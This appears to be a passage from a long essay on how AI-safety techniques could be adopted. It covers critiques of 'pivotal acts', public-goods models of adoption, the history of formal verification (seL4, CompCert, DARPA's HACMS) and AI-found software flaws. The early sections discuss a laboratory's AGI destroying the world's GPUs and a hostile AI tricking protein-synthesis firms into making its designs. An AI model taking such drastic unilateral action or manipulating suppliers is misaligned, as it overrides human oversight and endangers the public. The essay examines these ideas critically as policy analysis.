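The essay's author replied that an AI which does what humans want would have to wait until humans wanted this expansion, and that most people would be frightened by the growth of something stronger than themselves and would first try to restrain it. Somebody would have to persuade them in any remotely democratic plan. The commenter answered that the same expansion might let its owner safely disarm other nuclear powers, so rivals would have to make a deal or race. That seems right, but it weakens the plan's claim to need nobody's permission, because a nuclear power that expects a rival to be able to disarm it has a strong reason to act first. Byrnes's point about trust therefore applies to rival states as well as to the defender's own public.

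### Politics after the act

Critics also object that a pivotal act treats a political problem as a technical one. Whether anyone may build AGI is a question about what some people may forbid others to do. People can settle it by agreement, with some enforcement against those who break the rules, or a minority can settle it by overwhelming force. These critics consider "pivotal act" a euphemism for the second option.

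In the discussion beneath that essay, a reader called dr_s made a similar complaint by imagining a laboratory that tells a visitor its AGI will do something drastic but can't say what. Another reader fairly objected that this gets the idea backwards, because Yudkowsky introduced pivotal acts to make people say exactly what they would do with an AGI instead of leaving the decision to the machine. But the objection doesn't answer dr_s's main worry, which is that most people and organisations do not want someone else to make a decision like this for them and will not simply let it happen. The reply was that if the rest of the world had coordinated successfully, nobody would be in a position to perform a pivotal act, so anyone who is in that position can infer that coordination has failed and should choose the least bad option left. This is a decent argument about what to do in an emergency,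 but it is much weaker as a policy that a laboratory adopts years ahead, because the preparations may help to cause the failure of coordination.

The political problem would also return after the act. If machines melted every GPU, the factories that make them would remain, and their owners would start again unless something kept stopping them. Whoever controlled the means of stopping them would be making and enforcing rules for the whole world, and so governing it, whether or not they had meant to. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that even if a laboratory built a safe superintelligence and attempted no such act, the world would need nearly the same rules, because they would still have to bind everyone except a handful of trusted laboratories.

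### The people who could stop it

Even an act without outside approval depends on many people, starting with the laboratory's own staff. Suppose 200 employees have to know enough to object, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing, resigning in public protest or telling a journalist. The chance that none of them does is about 13 percent. A laboratory can keep the group smaller or hire people who are fully committed, but then it faces the suspicion and recklessness that Critch describes.

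A laboratory also depends on suppliers for chips, electricity and often data centres, and any of them could cut it off. To make microscopic machines, it would need a way to turn its designs into physical objects. MIRI imagines a hostile AI that emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then gets an unsuspecting person to mix the results. A laboratory could use the same firms in the same way without their agreeing to the act, but they could prevent it by checking their orders.

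Its own government could seize the computers, and other governments might do worse. dr_s pointed out that some military equipment contains GPUs, so destroying all GPUs would be an act of war, or at least sabotage, against many countries at once.

The output can take effect without any of these people deciding to use it, as long as they don't stop it. This is often easier to arrange than agreement, because a laboratory can rely on their ignorance or slowness. But secrecy and speed are also hard to achieve, and Yudkowsky's own scenario begins with a great deal of cooperation. In his conversation with Ngo, the period when only a few actors have AGI comes about in the best case, after people have resolved many other social difficulties.

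### Consent and force

A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build a safe AI of almost unlimited power in a basement would need no political ability, and a ruler who already controlled the world would need no technical ability. The commenter found neither case plausible and expected any realistic plan to need some of both abilities. The commenter also noted that a weaker and less general AI is safer to test, so a plan should use the weakest one that can do the job.

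Together, these remarks imply that political agreement has a direct value for safety. To stop anyone from training a very large AI model, a laboratory acting alone and against everyone's wishes would need something like the machines that melt GPUs, and an AI powerful enough to design them. A single government can use inspectors and police to stop such training within its borders, but developers abroad will continue. If every country that makes or buys advanced chips agrees, the only new technology needed might be a chip that reports very large training runs, which human-model-free AI could plausibly design.

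Agreement takes time, though, and a single important country can withhold it. If Yudkowsky is right that the world will have two years at most, a treaty that takes five would come too late, however modest its technical demands. Agreement also doesn't eliminate the need for force, because somebody still has to deal with a developer who ignores the treaty. But it lets ordinary officials use that force under rules that others can challenge, and they need much less of it.

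This trade-off is awkward for human-model-free AI. Keeping the AI narrow limits what its owners could do by force, so they will usually need other people's consent and will have to win it without the AI's help.

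## How many actors must adopt: a simple model

A technical output that depends on other people's consent may need one adopter, most of the possible adopters, or all of them. Economists have a way of sorting such cases that comes from the study of public goods, such as clean air or national defence, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay for them. Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everyone contributed. In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that it can instead depend only on the largest contribution (the best-shot case) or only on the smallest (the weakest-link case).

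The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, explains the difference using a city's defences. If the strength of the wall depends on the builders' total work, their contributions add up. If the wall varies in height and attackers will climb over the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the height of that point. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters. Varian was mainly interested in computer systems, whose reliability depends on the efforts of many programmers and administrators.

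One problem can contain more than one type. Scott Barrett, who applied the distinction to global problems in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the example of polio. Learning how to make a vaccine was a best-shot problem, and a private American foundation paid for research on both main vaccines. Eradicating the disease is a weakest-link problem, because the whole effort can fail if one country doesn't eliminate polio. Like the vaccine recipe, a proof or design needs only one discoverer, but how many actors must adopt it depends on what they have to do with it.

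In a threshold problem, contributions add up as in the summed case, but the total has no effect until it reaches a certain level. If each actor either adopts or doesn't, the total is the number of adopters, and the threshold is the number required, *k*. In that case, a best-shot problem is a threshold problem where *k* is 1, and a weakest-link problem is one where *k* equals the number of actors.

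Effort that comes in degrees needs a more general formula. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his earlier article, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, X is the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, X equals the smallest contribution, which is the weakest-link case. If the weights fall gradually from the smallest contribution to the largest, the worst performer matters most but everyone else's effort still helps. Cornes (2007) calls this a weaker-link case. Computer security is often like this, since an attacker who gets in through the most careless company may still have to break into others.

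### Ten developers

Suppose that ten developers could each adopt a safety technique, and that each does so independently with probability *p*. If one adopter is enough, the technique fails only when all ten refuse, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. If all ten must adopt it, the chance is p¹⁰. If at least seven must, it is the sum of the chances of exactly seven, eight, nine and ten adopters. The chance of exactly *j* adopters is

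C(10, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ʲ

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* developers out of ten. For p = 0.5, all 1,024 combinations of decisions are equally likely, and 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 176 of them have at least seven adopters, which gives about 0.17.

| Chance that each developer adopts | One is enough | At least seven must adopt | All ten must adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
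| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.17 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | about 1 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | about 1 | 0.99 | 0.35 |

If each of ten developers has a 90 percent chance of adopting a technique, it is very likely to succeed when seven adopters are enough. If all ten must adopt, it fails about two times in three. Even a 50 percent chance of unanimity requires each developer to adopt with a probability of about 93 percent. The chance of unanimity falls as the number of developers grows, reaching 12 percent with twenty developers and p = 0.9.

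Real developers do not decide independently, because they face many of the same customers, investors, laws and news. These shared pressures tend to make them adopt or refuse together, which raises both the chance that all of them adopt and the chance that none do. Suppose *p* is 0.9 after an accident has frightened the industry and 0.1 otherwise, and the two situations are equally likely. The average is still 0.5, but the chance of at least one adopter falls from 0.999 to 0.83, while the chance of all ten rises from 0.001 to 0.17. The chance of at least seven rises from 0.17 to 0.49.

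Correlation between developers' choices can either raise or lower the chance of reaching a threshold, though. If the ten developers always made the same choice, every number in a row of the table would equal that row's *p*. With *p* = 0.9, the chance of at least seven adopters would fall from 0.99 to 0.9.

Barrett observes that countries rarely decide independently whether to join a treaty. Canada hesitated before ratifying the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, partly because the United States, its neighbour and largest trading partner, had declined to ratify it.

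Competition can have the opposite effect. If a safety technique makes products slower or more expensive, each new adopter gives the remaining developers a better chance to win customers by refusing. In an extreme case, exactly nine of the ten developers always adopt. If each is equally likely to be the one that refuses, *p* is still 0.9, but the chance that all ten adopt is zero. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods describes the same problem with pollution. When some countries cut their emissions, their industries' costs rise, and production moves to countries that have not made cuts.

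### What developers expect of each other

Incentives also affect *p*. In Varian's model, each actor compares its benefit from a working system with the cost of its own effort. In the summed and best-shot cases, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing actor, who therefore sets the level for everyone. If costs vary, adding actors makes a summed system more reliable, because a newcomer may have a low cost, but makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer may have a very high one.

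Actors can fail to solve a weakest-link problem even when they all want it solved. Michael Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* repeats a textbook game in which contributing costs each of two players 1, and each receives 2 if both contribute. A player who contributes gains 1 if the other does too and loses 1 otherwise, so contributing makes sense only if the other player is more than 50 percent likely to contribute. With ten developers and the same payoffs, each must think it more than 50 percent likely that all nine others will adopt. If their decisions are independent, each of the nine must be about 93 percent likely to adopt. A public commitment by the most doubtful developer could therefore help more than another proof that the technique works.

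When one adopter is enough, the same payoffs create a different problem, because each developer would rather someone else adopted. If all ten reason alike and cannot coordinate, each adopts with a probability of only about 7 percent in equilibrium. The chance that anyone adopts is then about 54 percent, compared with 75 percent if there were only two developers. The 0.999 in the table may therefore be much too high, since it is based on a *p* of 0.5. A developer that would benefit on balance from adopting, and knows that nobody else will, has good reason to go ahead. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory on people making contributions in turn and, as expected, found the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games.

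This is only mildly reassuring about weakest-link problems, because every player in the experiments stood to gain from success. Every country also stood to gain from smallpox eradication, since even the last one to eliminate the disease could then stop vaccinating. Barrett cites estimates that eradication cost about $100 million more than continued control and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Eradication still nearly failed, and some poor countries needed outside help to do their part. A developer that thinks warnings about AI are exaggerated may see no comparable gain in adopting a safety technique.

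Varian's remedy for weak links is a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of care, and anyone who falls below it must pay the others' losses if the system fails. With the right standard, each actor prefers to meet it as long as the others do. But the rule works only if the court has power over every actor, and the penalty deters little if the failure is a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to collect it. For a technique that every developer in the world must adopt, the rule would have to apply across borders, and setting it up would itself be political adoption.

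### Why the first adopters may gain nothing

Some techniques are worth little to their users until other people use them too. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models this problem for protocols, the shared rules by which computers communicate. In the model, user *i* has a cost cᵢ of adopting and a benefit bᵢ(A), where A is the set of all adopters. The benefit can grow as others adopt but never shrinks. Economists call this effect of one user's adoption on others an adoption externality. Users wait to adopt until their benefit exceeds their cost. If the benefit starts below the cost for everyone, nobody adopts, even when a large group would gain by adopting together.

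Their example is email with digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Bob installs the system and then receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her email, but it may be genuine if she hasn't adopted the system, and Bob usually can't tell whether she has. If he accepts unsigned messages, forgers can still fool him. If he rejects them, he misses messages from everyone who hasn't adopted the system. Either way, he has gone to the trouble of installing something that so far does him little good.

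For a network in which each new adopter adds somewhat less value than the one before, Ozment and Schechter use the formula

B(x) = ln(1 + (eᴹ − 1)x)

where *x* is the fraction of users who have adopted and M is the benefit to each user if everyone has. Suppose M is 3 and adoption costs 1.5. Everyone would get back twice what they paid if they all adopted, but nobody gains until about 18 percent have done so. Lowering the cost to 1 reduces this tipping point to about 9 percent.

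A government therefore may not have to compel everyone. It could require its own agencies and suppliers to adopt, and if they made up 18 percent of users, the rest would have reason to follow. Ozment and Schechter also suggest subsidies, agreements among likely early adopters, and bundling the new technology with something useful from the start. Some protocols have spread within single organisations first, but Trammell (2018), in *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, judged optional security protocols difficult to deploy.

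Something similar could happen with AI safety. Suppose a company can prove that it ran certain tests on a model before releasing it. As long as most good models come without such a proof, customers cannot treat its absence as a warning, so the company gains little by providing one.

### A better technique or more persuasion

People who lobby for AI safety laws sometimes say that the value of a policy idea is its quality multiplied by the power of the advocacy behind it, or Q × P. If nobody promotes an idea, P is zero and the idea has no value, however good it is. This makes sense for a bill, which cannot become law unless politicians champion it. A design is also worth nothing if nobody uses it.

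But multiplying quality by advocacy treats them as separate, and for a technique they often aren't. Engineers may adopt a program because it saves them money, without any campaign. Let T be the benefit of a technique if every developer used it, after subtracting what it costs to use, and let A(T) be the share of developers who adopt it. If each adopter contributes equally, the value actually achieved is

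V = T · A(T)

and the effect of a small improvement is

dV/dT = A + T · A′(T)

The first term, A, is the gain among developers who already use the technique. If only a fifth of developers use it, only a fifth of an improvement reaches the world through them. The second term, T·A′(T), is the gain from new adopters. A′(T) is the change in adoption per unit of improvement, and it is multiplied by T because each new adopter gets the full benefit of the technique.

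Suppose 20 percent of developers use the technique and T is 10, so V is 2. A year of persuasion would raise adoption to 30 percent and V to 3. If engineers instead spent the year making the technique cheaper to run, T might rise to 11. If most of the other developers had refused because of the cost, adoption might also rise to 50 percent, and V would be 5.5. In this case, reducing the cost is a much better use of the year than persuasion, and almost all of the gain comes from new adopters.

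Now suppose the technique requires developers to let outsiders inspect their models, and most refuse because they want to keep their methods secret. The same engineering work raises T to 11 but adoption only to 22 percent, so V is 2.42. Persuading 60 percent of developers to accept inspection, perhaps with the help of a law, would raise V to 6. The better option depends mainly on why developers refuse.

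The second term can also be negative. A stricter inspection system might raise T from 10 to 14 but reduce adoption from 20 to 12 percent. V would then fall from 2 to 1.68, even though the technique had improved. In general, an improvement lowers V if a 1 percent increase in T causes adoption to fall by more than 1 percent.

V = T · A(T) applies when each developer that adopts the technique adds to the total benefit. If all ten developers must adopt, and each does so independently with probability *p*, then p¹⁰ replaces the share who adopt, and increases in *p* matter most when *p* is already high. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the chance of success only from about 0.001 to 0.006, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases it from about 0.35 to 0.60. If one adopter is enough and *p* is already 0.5, persuasion can add almost nothing, and improving the technique makes more sense.

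### A proof, a design and a tool

Sandler (2006) found that the way contributions combine can greatly change which policies make sense for alliances, counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons. The same is true of technical outputs, where the way contributions combine depends on how people use the outputs.

Companies could make a dangerous AI model harder to steal by using an operating system whose kernel is proven to keep each program out of the others' memory. If only one company has such a model, only that company needs to adopt the kernel. If ten companies have equally dangerous models, protecting them is a weakest-link problem in which all ten need to adopt it, because a thief needs only one copy. When each company adopts it independently with probability p = 0.9, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one does not. The proof is therefore most useful early, before many companies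 have such models.

Some apparent weakest-link problems are less strict than this. Hirshleifer's main example was a low island where each resident builds a dyke along part of the coast, and the sea floods everyone over the lowest dyke. Brooks objects that a nervous resident can build a dyke around his own land. If two people share a square island equally, he has to build a dyke as long as three sides of the island instead of two. His neighbour can use the dividing wall and build only two sides' length, so together they build five when four would have been enough. Similarly, a hospital can cut its network off from a careless supplier, though this has drawbacks. But a company that secures its own computers does not protect itself from what a thief does with a model stolen from somebody else.

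A chip design that reports large training runs works only if enough chip makers adopt it. If there were ten makers of equal size, and a dangerous training run needed more chips than three of them could supply, adoption by the other seven would keep anyone from gathering enough unmonitored chips for the run. This threshold would rise over time as unmonitored chips accumulated and developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips. Eventually all ten makers might have to adopt the design.

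Using a tool to find software flaws is partly a best-shot problem. If thousands of hospitals run the same program, one person with the tool can find a flaw and report it for all of them. Protecting patients is closer to a summed problem, because each hospital that installs the repair protects its own patients. But if the hospitals share a network, an attacker may need only one hospital that has not installed the repair.

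## Formal methods: which proofs were taken up, and why

Computer scientists have known how to prove programs correct since the 1960s, so software offers a long record of what people do with proofs. Most programs still have no such proof, although a few industries use them routinely. Proving programs correct is part of formal methods, a field of mathematical techniques for specifying, designing and checking computer systems. In theorem proving, people usually write the proof and a computer checks it. In model checking, a program explores every state a design can reach and, if it finds an error, lists the steps that lead there.

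### What a proof covers and what it leaves out

Suppose the specification for an insulin pump's program is that it never gives more than 10 units at once. When the program receives a request for *r* units, it gives 10 if *r* is greater than 10, and *r* otherwise. The proof that it meets the specification has two cases. If *r* is greater than 10, the dose is exactly 10. If it isn't, the dose is *r*, which is at most 10. These cases cover every possible request, so the program always meets its specification.

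Testing can rarely show that a program works for every input. Congdon (2025), in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, compares a test to an experiment, which shows only that the code works under the conditions someone tried. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

But a program that always gives 0 units also meets this specification, and it would leave the patient without insulin. So the engineer adds that the dose must never be negative and must equal *r* whenever *r* is between 0 and 10. When she tries to prove that her original program meets the new specification, she finds that it would give −5 units if a faulty sensor requested −5, and she fixes it. A patient who presses the button ten times in an hour can still receive 100 units, because the specification limits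 each dose but not the total over time.

The proof also assumes that the rest of the pump works. The compiler, which translates the engineer's code into instructions for the chip, might introduce an error. The chip might be faulty, or the motor might deliver twice the dose the program calls for. Engineers can extend a proof to the compiler and the chip's logic, but they still have to trust the physical parts.

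### seL4, CompCert and the hackers

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (an operating system kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the machine). Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always matches an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of low-level code and the start-up code were correct. If those assumptions hold, seL4 can never crash or loop endlessly, and no program running on it can subvert it with malicious input.

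The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and took 2.2 person-years to design and write. Its proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into reusable tools and methods. The proof is 200,000 lines long, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. Each line of C therefore required 23 lines of proof and about half a working day of proof work. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of this kind to take 8 person-years in all, about twice their estimate for an ordinary kernel with no proof.

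Students using the kernel and engineers moving it to another type of chip had found 16 defects in the C code before the proof uncovered 144 more. Many were simple typing errors, but often serious enough to crash the kernel or let an attacker in. Klein and colleagues concede that their proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what users want. According to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, they have since removed one of their main assumptions by extending the proof to the instructions that the chip runs.

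CompCert is a verified compiler for C. Xavier Leroy, of the French research institute INRIA, proved that the instructions it produces behave as the original program does. This took about three person-years. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) suggests two reasons why CompCert needed so much less work than the seL4 kernel. A compiler's correct behaviour is easy to state, whereas a kernel's takes thousands of lines. A compiler also works in separate stages, so Leroy could prove them one at a time. Programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12 percent slower than those compiled with GCC, a standard free compiler, at a common setting.

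The best independent test of CompCert came from John Regehr and his colleagues, who built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to test compilers. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) reports that every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong instructions. CompCert's bugs were in a front end that Leroy had not verified and in his description of the hardware. After six years of computer time, Csmith had found no wrong translations in the verified part. This is unusually good evidence that the proof worked, because the testers were trying to break the compiler.

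In some further tests, later versions of CompCert stopped with an internal error, according to a reply beneath Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. Such a failure is inconvenient for a programmer, but much safer than an aircraft running wrong instructions.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested verified software on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Professional hackers first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles, with full access to their source code, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The hackers could take over a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer. Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved, among other things, that it would ignore any command without valid credentials. The hackers had another six weeks to attack the rebuilt version and could not get in.

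In the next round, the researchers installed seL4 on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The kernel separated the flight-critical software from an ordinary Linux system, which ran a camera application on the quadcopter. This time the hackers began with complete control of the Linux system. They destroyed the quadcopter's camera software in mid-flight, but could not affect anything the quadcopter needed to fly. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

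The team had compromised the original vehicles under similar conditions, so its failure to break in over six weeks reflects a real improvement. But one team's failure does not prove that nobody could break in, and the rules excluded physical attacks and hardware faults.

### How far these successes spread

seL4 is free to download, but no major desktop, server or phone operating system uses it as its kernel. It runs mainly in defence equipment and in specialised computers inside other products, such as cars. On a page now archived, Trustworthy Systems told smartphone owners that their phones might already contain OKL4, a similar kernel without seL4's proof. Phone makers were content to sell phones with an unverified kernel, though they had adopted OKL4 before seL4's proof existed and so weren't rejecting verification.

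Companies can buy CompCert for commercial use, and one customer, the German engine maker MTU, used it for software that controls emergency generators in nuclear power plants. Most C programmers still use GCC or Clang, which have no comparable proof. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues compared eight verified systems and regarded all except seL4 and CompCert as research prototypes.

DARPA hoped that military buyers would start to demand proofs, and that contractors would then use their new skills on civilian products such as pacemakers. HACMS researchers did study how to apply their tools to ground robots, ships' control systems and satellites. Fisher reports in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the programme's success also led Congress to add a clause to a defence authorisation act. The clause directed the Defense Department to study such methods but did not require suppliers to use them.

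### Where proofs became routine

Chip makers had a stronger reason to adopt formal methods. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes gave wrong answers when dividing, because a table built into the chip lacked a few entries. Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed one. After a public outcry, it offered them to everyone and set aside $475 million. The company then invested heavily in formal verification, particularly for arithmetic.

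A software company can usually fix a mistake with an update, but a chip often can't be repaired after sale. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that more than half the effort of designing a modern chip goes into testing and verification. Proofs therefore gave chip makers a better way to do work they were already paying for. AMD, Arm, IBM and Intel have all used the same theorem prover, ACL2. Formal methods did not prevent every expensive error, since a later flaw in an Intel chipset cost an estimated $700 million. But each company could adopt them on its own, and it kept most of the savings.

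Railways adopted proofs partly to carry more passengers. The Paris transport operator, RATP, wanted to run trains closer together on the crowded RER A line, so it needed software that could safely control their speed. That project and the driverless Line 14 are among the successes of the B method, in which engineers turn a specification into code in small steps and prove each step correct. Alstom, a train manufacturer, has used the method to analyse a control system that now runs on about 100 metro lines.

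The European standard for railway software highly recommends formal methods for the most safety-critical systems. At the strictest level, a system may fail dangerously at most about once in a billion hours, or 114,000 years, which no realistic amount of testing could demonstrate. Prover, which sells verification tools, claims that they can halve on-site testing time. Ter Beek and colleagues knew of only one full cost-benefit analysis of formal methods, which covered railways, so the savings are less certain than the technical results.

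Manufacturers need a regulator's approval to sell an aircraft. The main software standard, DO-178C, requires extensive testing. DO-333, a supplement published in 2011, explains how manufacturers can use formal proofs in place of some of those tests. Specialists from industry and government wrote it, and American and European regulators accept it. Airbus had already replaced some tests of small pieces of code with proofs on its A380. Regulators' acceptance of DO-333 made proofs more valuable to manufacturers but did not make them mandatory.

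Amazon adopted formal methods without a regulator requiring it to. Its cloud-computing division, AWS, runs services so large that a one-in-a-million event can happen every second. According to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), its engineers have used TLA+ since 2011. TLA+ is a language for describing a design precisely enough for a model checker to explore it. This can find errors in the design, but programmers may still make mistakes when they turn the design into code. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes TLA+ as central to the company's early approach. Many teams now use another language, P, which describes a system as a set of machines that send each other messages. Amazon's developers were already used to thinking this way, according to P's *Case Studies*.

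Other Amazon tools hide the mathematics altogether. One, Zelkova, checks whether the access rules for a customer's data would let in anyone they shouldn't. Instead of writing a specification, customers see a list of who could gain access and mark each entry as intended or not. By late 2022, Zelkova and the services built on it were generating more than a billion logical queries a day. Byron Cook, who founded the group responsible, said that many of Amazon's leaders were sceptical in 2016 and that successes in areas such as storage and cryptography changed their minds. He credits tools that "quietly but reliably change the behaviour of engineers". Amazon has an interest in praising its own security, but it is unlikely to run that many queries just for publicity.

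Cryptography suits formal verification well. A public standard usually gives the exact formula a program must compute, so most of the specification already exists. The code is also short, and one mistake can expose the secrets of everyone who uses it. In 2017, Mozilla put verified code for a common key-exchange method into its Firefox browser. The code came from HACL*, a library built mainly by researchers at INRIA and Microsoft, and it was faster than the code it replaced. Linux's developers accepted verified code for the same method in 2020, along with WireGuard, a program for making encrypted connections. Users received the new code in ordinary updates and didn't need to know about the proof.

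Amazon has gone further with s2n-bignum, a library whose code comes with proofs that it computes the right answers. The library also resists attacks that infer secrets from how long a calculation takes. Ter Beek and colleagues, who include an Amazon employee, report that it is at least as fast as any comparable library.

### What the experts blamed

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, by Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, asked 170 leading specialists about their field in June 2020, and 130 replied. About 64 percent called the effect of formal methods on industrial software development a partial success, 29 percent a partial failure, and only 3 percent a success. About 27 percent thought formal methods were ready for extensive use in industry, while 68 percent thought they were ready only for limited use.

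Each expert could choose up to twelve reasons why more companies did not use formal methods. The most common answers were:

| Barrier | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools are limited and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods do not fit into the way industry designs products | 66.9% |
| They are hard to learn | 63.8% |
| Developers do not want to change how they work | 62.3% |
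| Managers do not know about them | 57.7% |
| Many companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% |

Only 27 percent of respondents chose high cost without an immediate benefit. That seems low, given that seL4's proof took several times as much work as the kernel itself. But the respondents had built their careers on formal methods, and the survey did not include companies that had considered these methods and decided against them. A manager at such a company might have put cost first.

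Lack of training could also result from low demand, since students have little reason to learn skills that few employers ask for. At Amazon, leaders supported the work after seeing it succeed, and the company built tools that people could use without special training. More university courses might help, but they would not give a company a reason to hire the graduates.

The survey is even less informative about politics. When Garavel and colleagues asked who could best spread formal methods in industry, their list of answers included universities, research institutes and several kinds of company, but not governments. Some experts added governments and certification authorities in their comments. One wrote that companies "get away with the consequences of their bad development". Another warned that official standards in some industries still mention methods from the 1980s, which delays the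 use of better ones.

### Whether AI makes proofs ordinary

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* that AI will turn formal verification from a fringe pursuit into a normal part of software engineering. He gives three reasons. First, language models may soon write proofs without human help, which would make verification far cheaper. Second, programmers lose much of the time AI saves them if they must carefully review the code it writes, and a proof could spare them that review. Third, language models often produce convincing nonsense, but a proof checker will reject any invalid proof.

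The first of these reasons has grown stronger since he wrote. Willison (2025) pointed to a March 2025 study in which JetBrains Research got promising results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old, in three languages for writing verified programs. The Lean version of OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof is about five times as long as the original seL4 proof. The two are not directly comparable, since a kernel's proof must cover memory, interrupts and many special cases that pure mathematics avoids. Still, the length of a proof now looks like much less of an obstacle than it did when people had to write every line.

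These benchmark results don't show that companies are using AI-written proofs in their products. A benchmark problem is usually short, comes with a specification and never changes, whereas commercial software changes constantly, and each change can invalidate part of the proof. Amazon reruns the proofs for its S3 storage service whenever developers change the code. It would be better evidence of adoption if companies did the same with AI-written proofs, or if Linux's maintainers accepted new code because an AI had proved it correct.

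Kleppmann's second reason depends on the specification. A programmer who doesn't read the code must still know what the AI has proved about it. The specification for a sorting program might take two lines. The abstract specification of seL4 has about 4,900 lines, against 8,700 lines of C, so reading it instead of the code would save only some of the work. For many business programs, nobody knows exactly what correct behaviour is until the program is in use. Ter Beek and colleagues note that written requirements are often vague, incomplete or confusing, which makes them very hard to turn into mathematics.

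Software can also help people get specifications right. NASA has a tool that translates requirements from a restricted form of English into logic, and Amazon lists who can access a customer's data, which lets people correct a specification by example. An AI that knew something about patients could ask the designer of the insulin pump whether a patient should be able to take ten doses in an hour. An AI without a model of humans might prove the program correct without noticing that its specification allowed a fatal overdose.

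AI is likely to help most where a good specification already exists or is easy to write, as in cryptography, compilers and parts of chip design. It could also remove two of the barriers in the survey, since engineers would need less training if they no longer wrote proofs themselves. It would do less about companies that pay too little attention to quality.

### Who paid for mistakes

The companies that adopted proofs usually bore much of the cost of their own errors. Intel had to replace its faulty chips, and Amazon runs the services its engineers design. A company that sells ordinary software can often release a patch and leave customers to bear the losses. Fisher and colleagues point out that society has traditionally not held software developers responsible for flaws in their code, and they think verification could become a very good investment if some developers had to pay for the damage.

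Adoption also depended on what the proof replaced. Klein and colleagues used an industry rule of thumb to calculate that a conventional high-level security certificate for seL4 would cost about $87 million, and they said it would provide much less assurance than their proof. The proof's 20 person-years of work is a bargain for a buyer who needs such a certificate, but an extra expense for a phone maker who doesn't. Chip designers, railway suppliers and aircraft makers were already spending heavily on tests, so proofs could save them money.

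Adoption was also easier when a company could add the verified part without redesigning everything else. Mozilla replaced existing code with verified code that did the same job, but a company that wants to use seL4 may have to reorganise its whole product around a different kernel. Verifying its current kernel instead would not be easy either, since Fisher and colleagues found it harder to verify existing code than to develop code and proof together.

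These conditions come mainly from success stories, often told by people who worked on the projects, and several of the conditions tend to occur together. A careful study would also need to include companies that met the same conditions but decided against formal methods. Still, the conditions explain why seL4's excellent technical results were not enough to get it into most computers.

No case of routine use needed a new treaty or a law making proofs compulsory. Intel, Amazon, Mozilla and Linux's developers chose to use proofs themselves, though public money had supported some of the research. Railways and aviation depended more on governments, which had long required evidence that trains and aircraft were safe, and a proof was one way to provide it. In HACMS, by contrast, the government paid for the proofs and saw them work, but did not then make them a general condition of sale.

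In all these cases, adopters could benefit even if their competitors did nothing. An AI company that uses a verified kernel to protect a dangerous model also benefits, because the kernel makes a valuable product harder to steal. But if thieves did steal the model, most of the harm from its misuse would fall on other people. The company therefore has a reason to spend up to what the theft would cost it on verification, but little commercial reason to spend more unless customers, insurers or governments hold it responsible for the harm to others.

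## Security fixes: from a discovered flaw to an installed patch

Most software has no proof of correctness, so people keep it secure by finding flaws and repairing them. A repair has six stages. A researcher finds a possible flaw, somebody confirms that it is real, and the researcher reports it to the program's maintainers. The maintainers write a fix and release it as a patch, which everyone who runs the program then has to install. The maintainers of a commercial program are usually the seller's employees. Open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse, often depend on a few volunteers.

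AI has recently made it much cheaper to find flaws, but has done less to speed up the later stages.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to secure important software before attackers had equally capable AI. It gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical.

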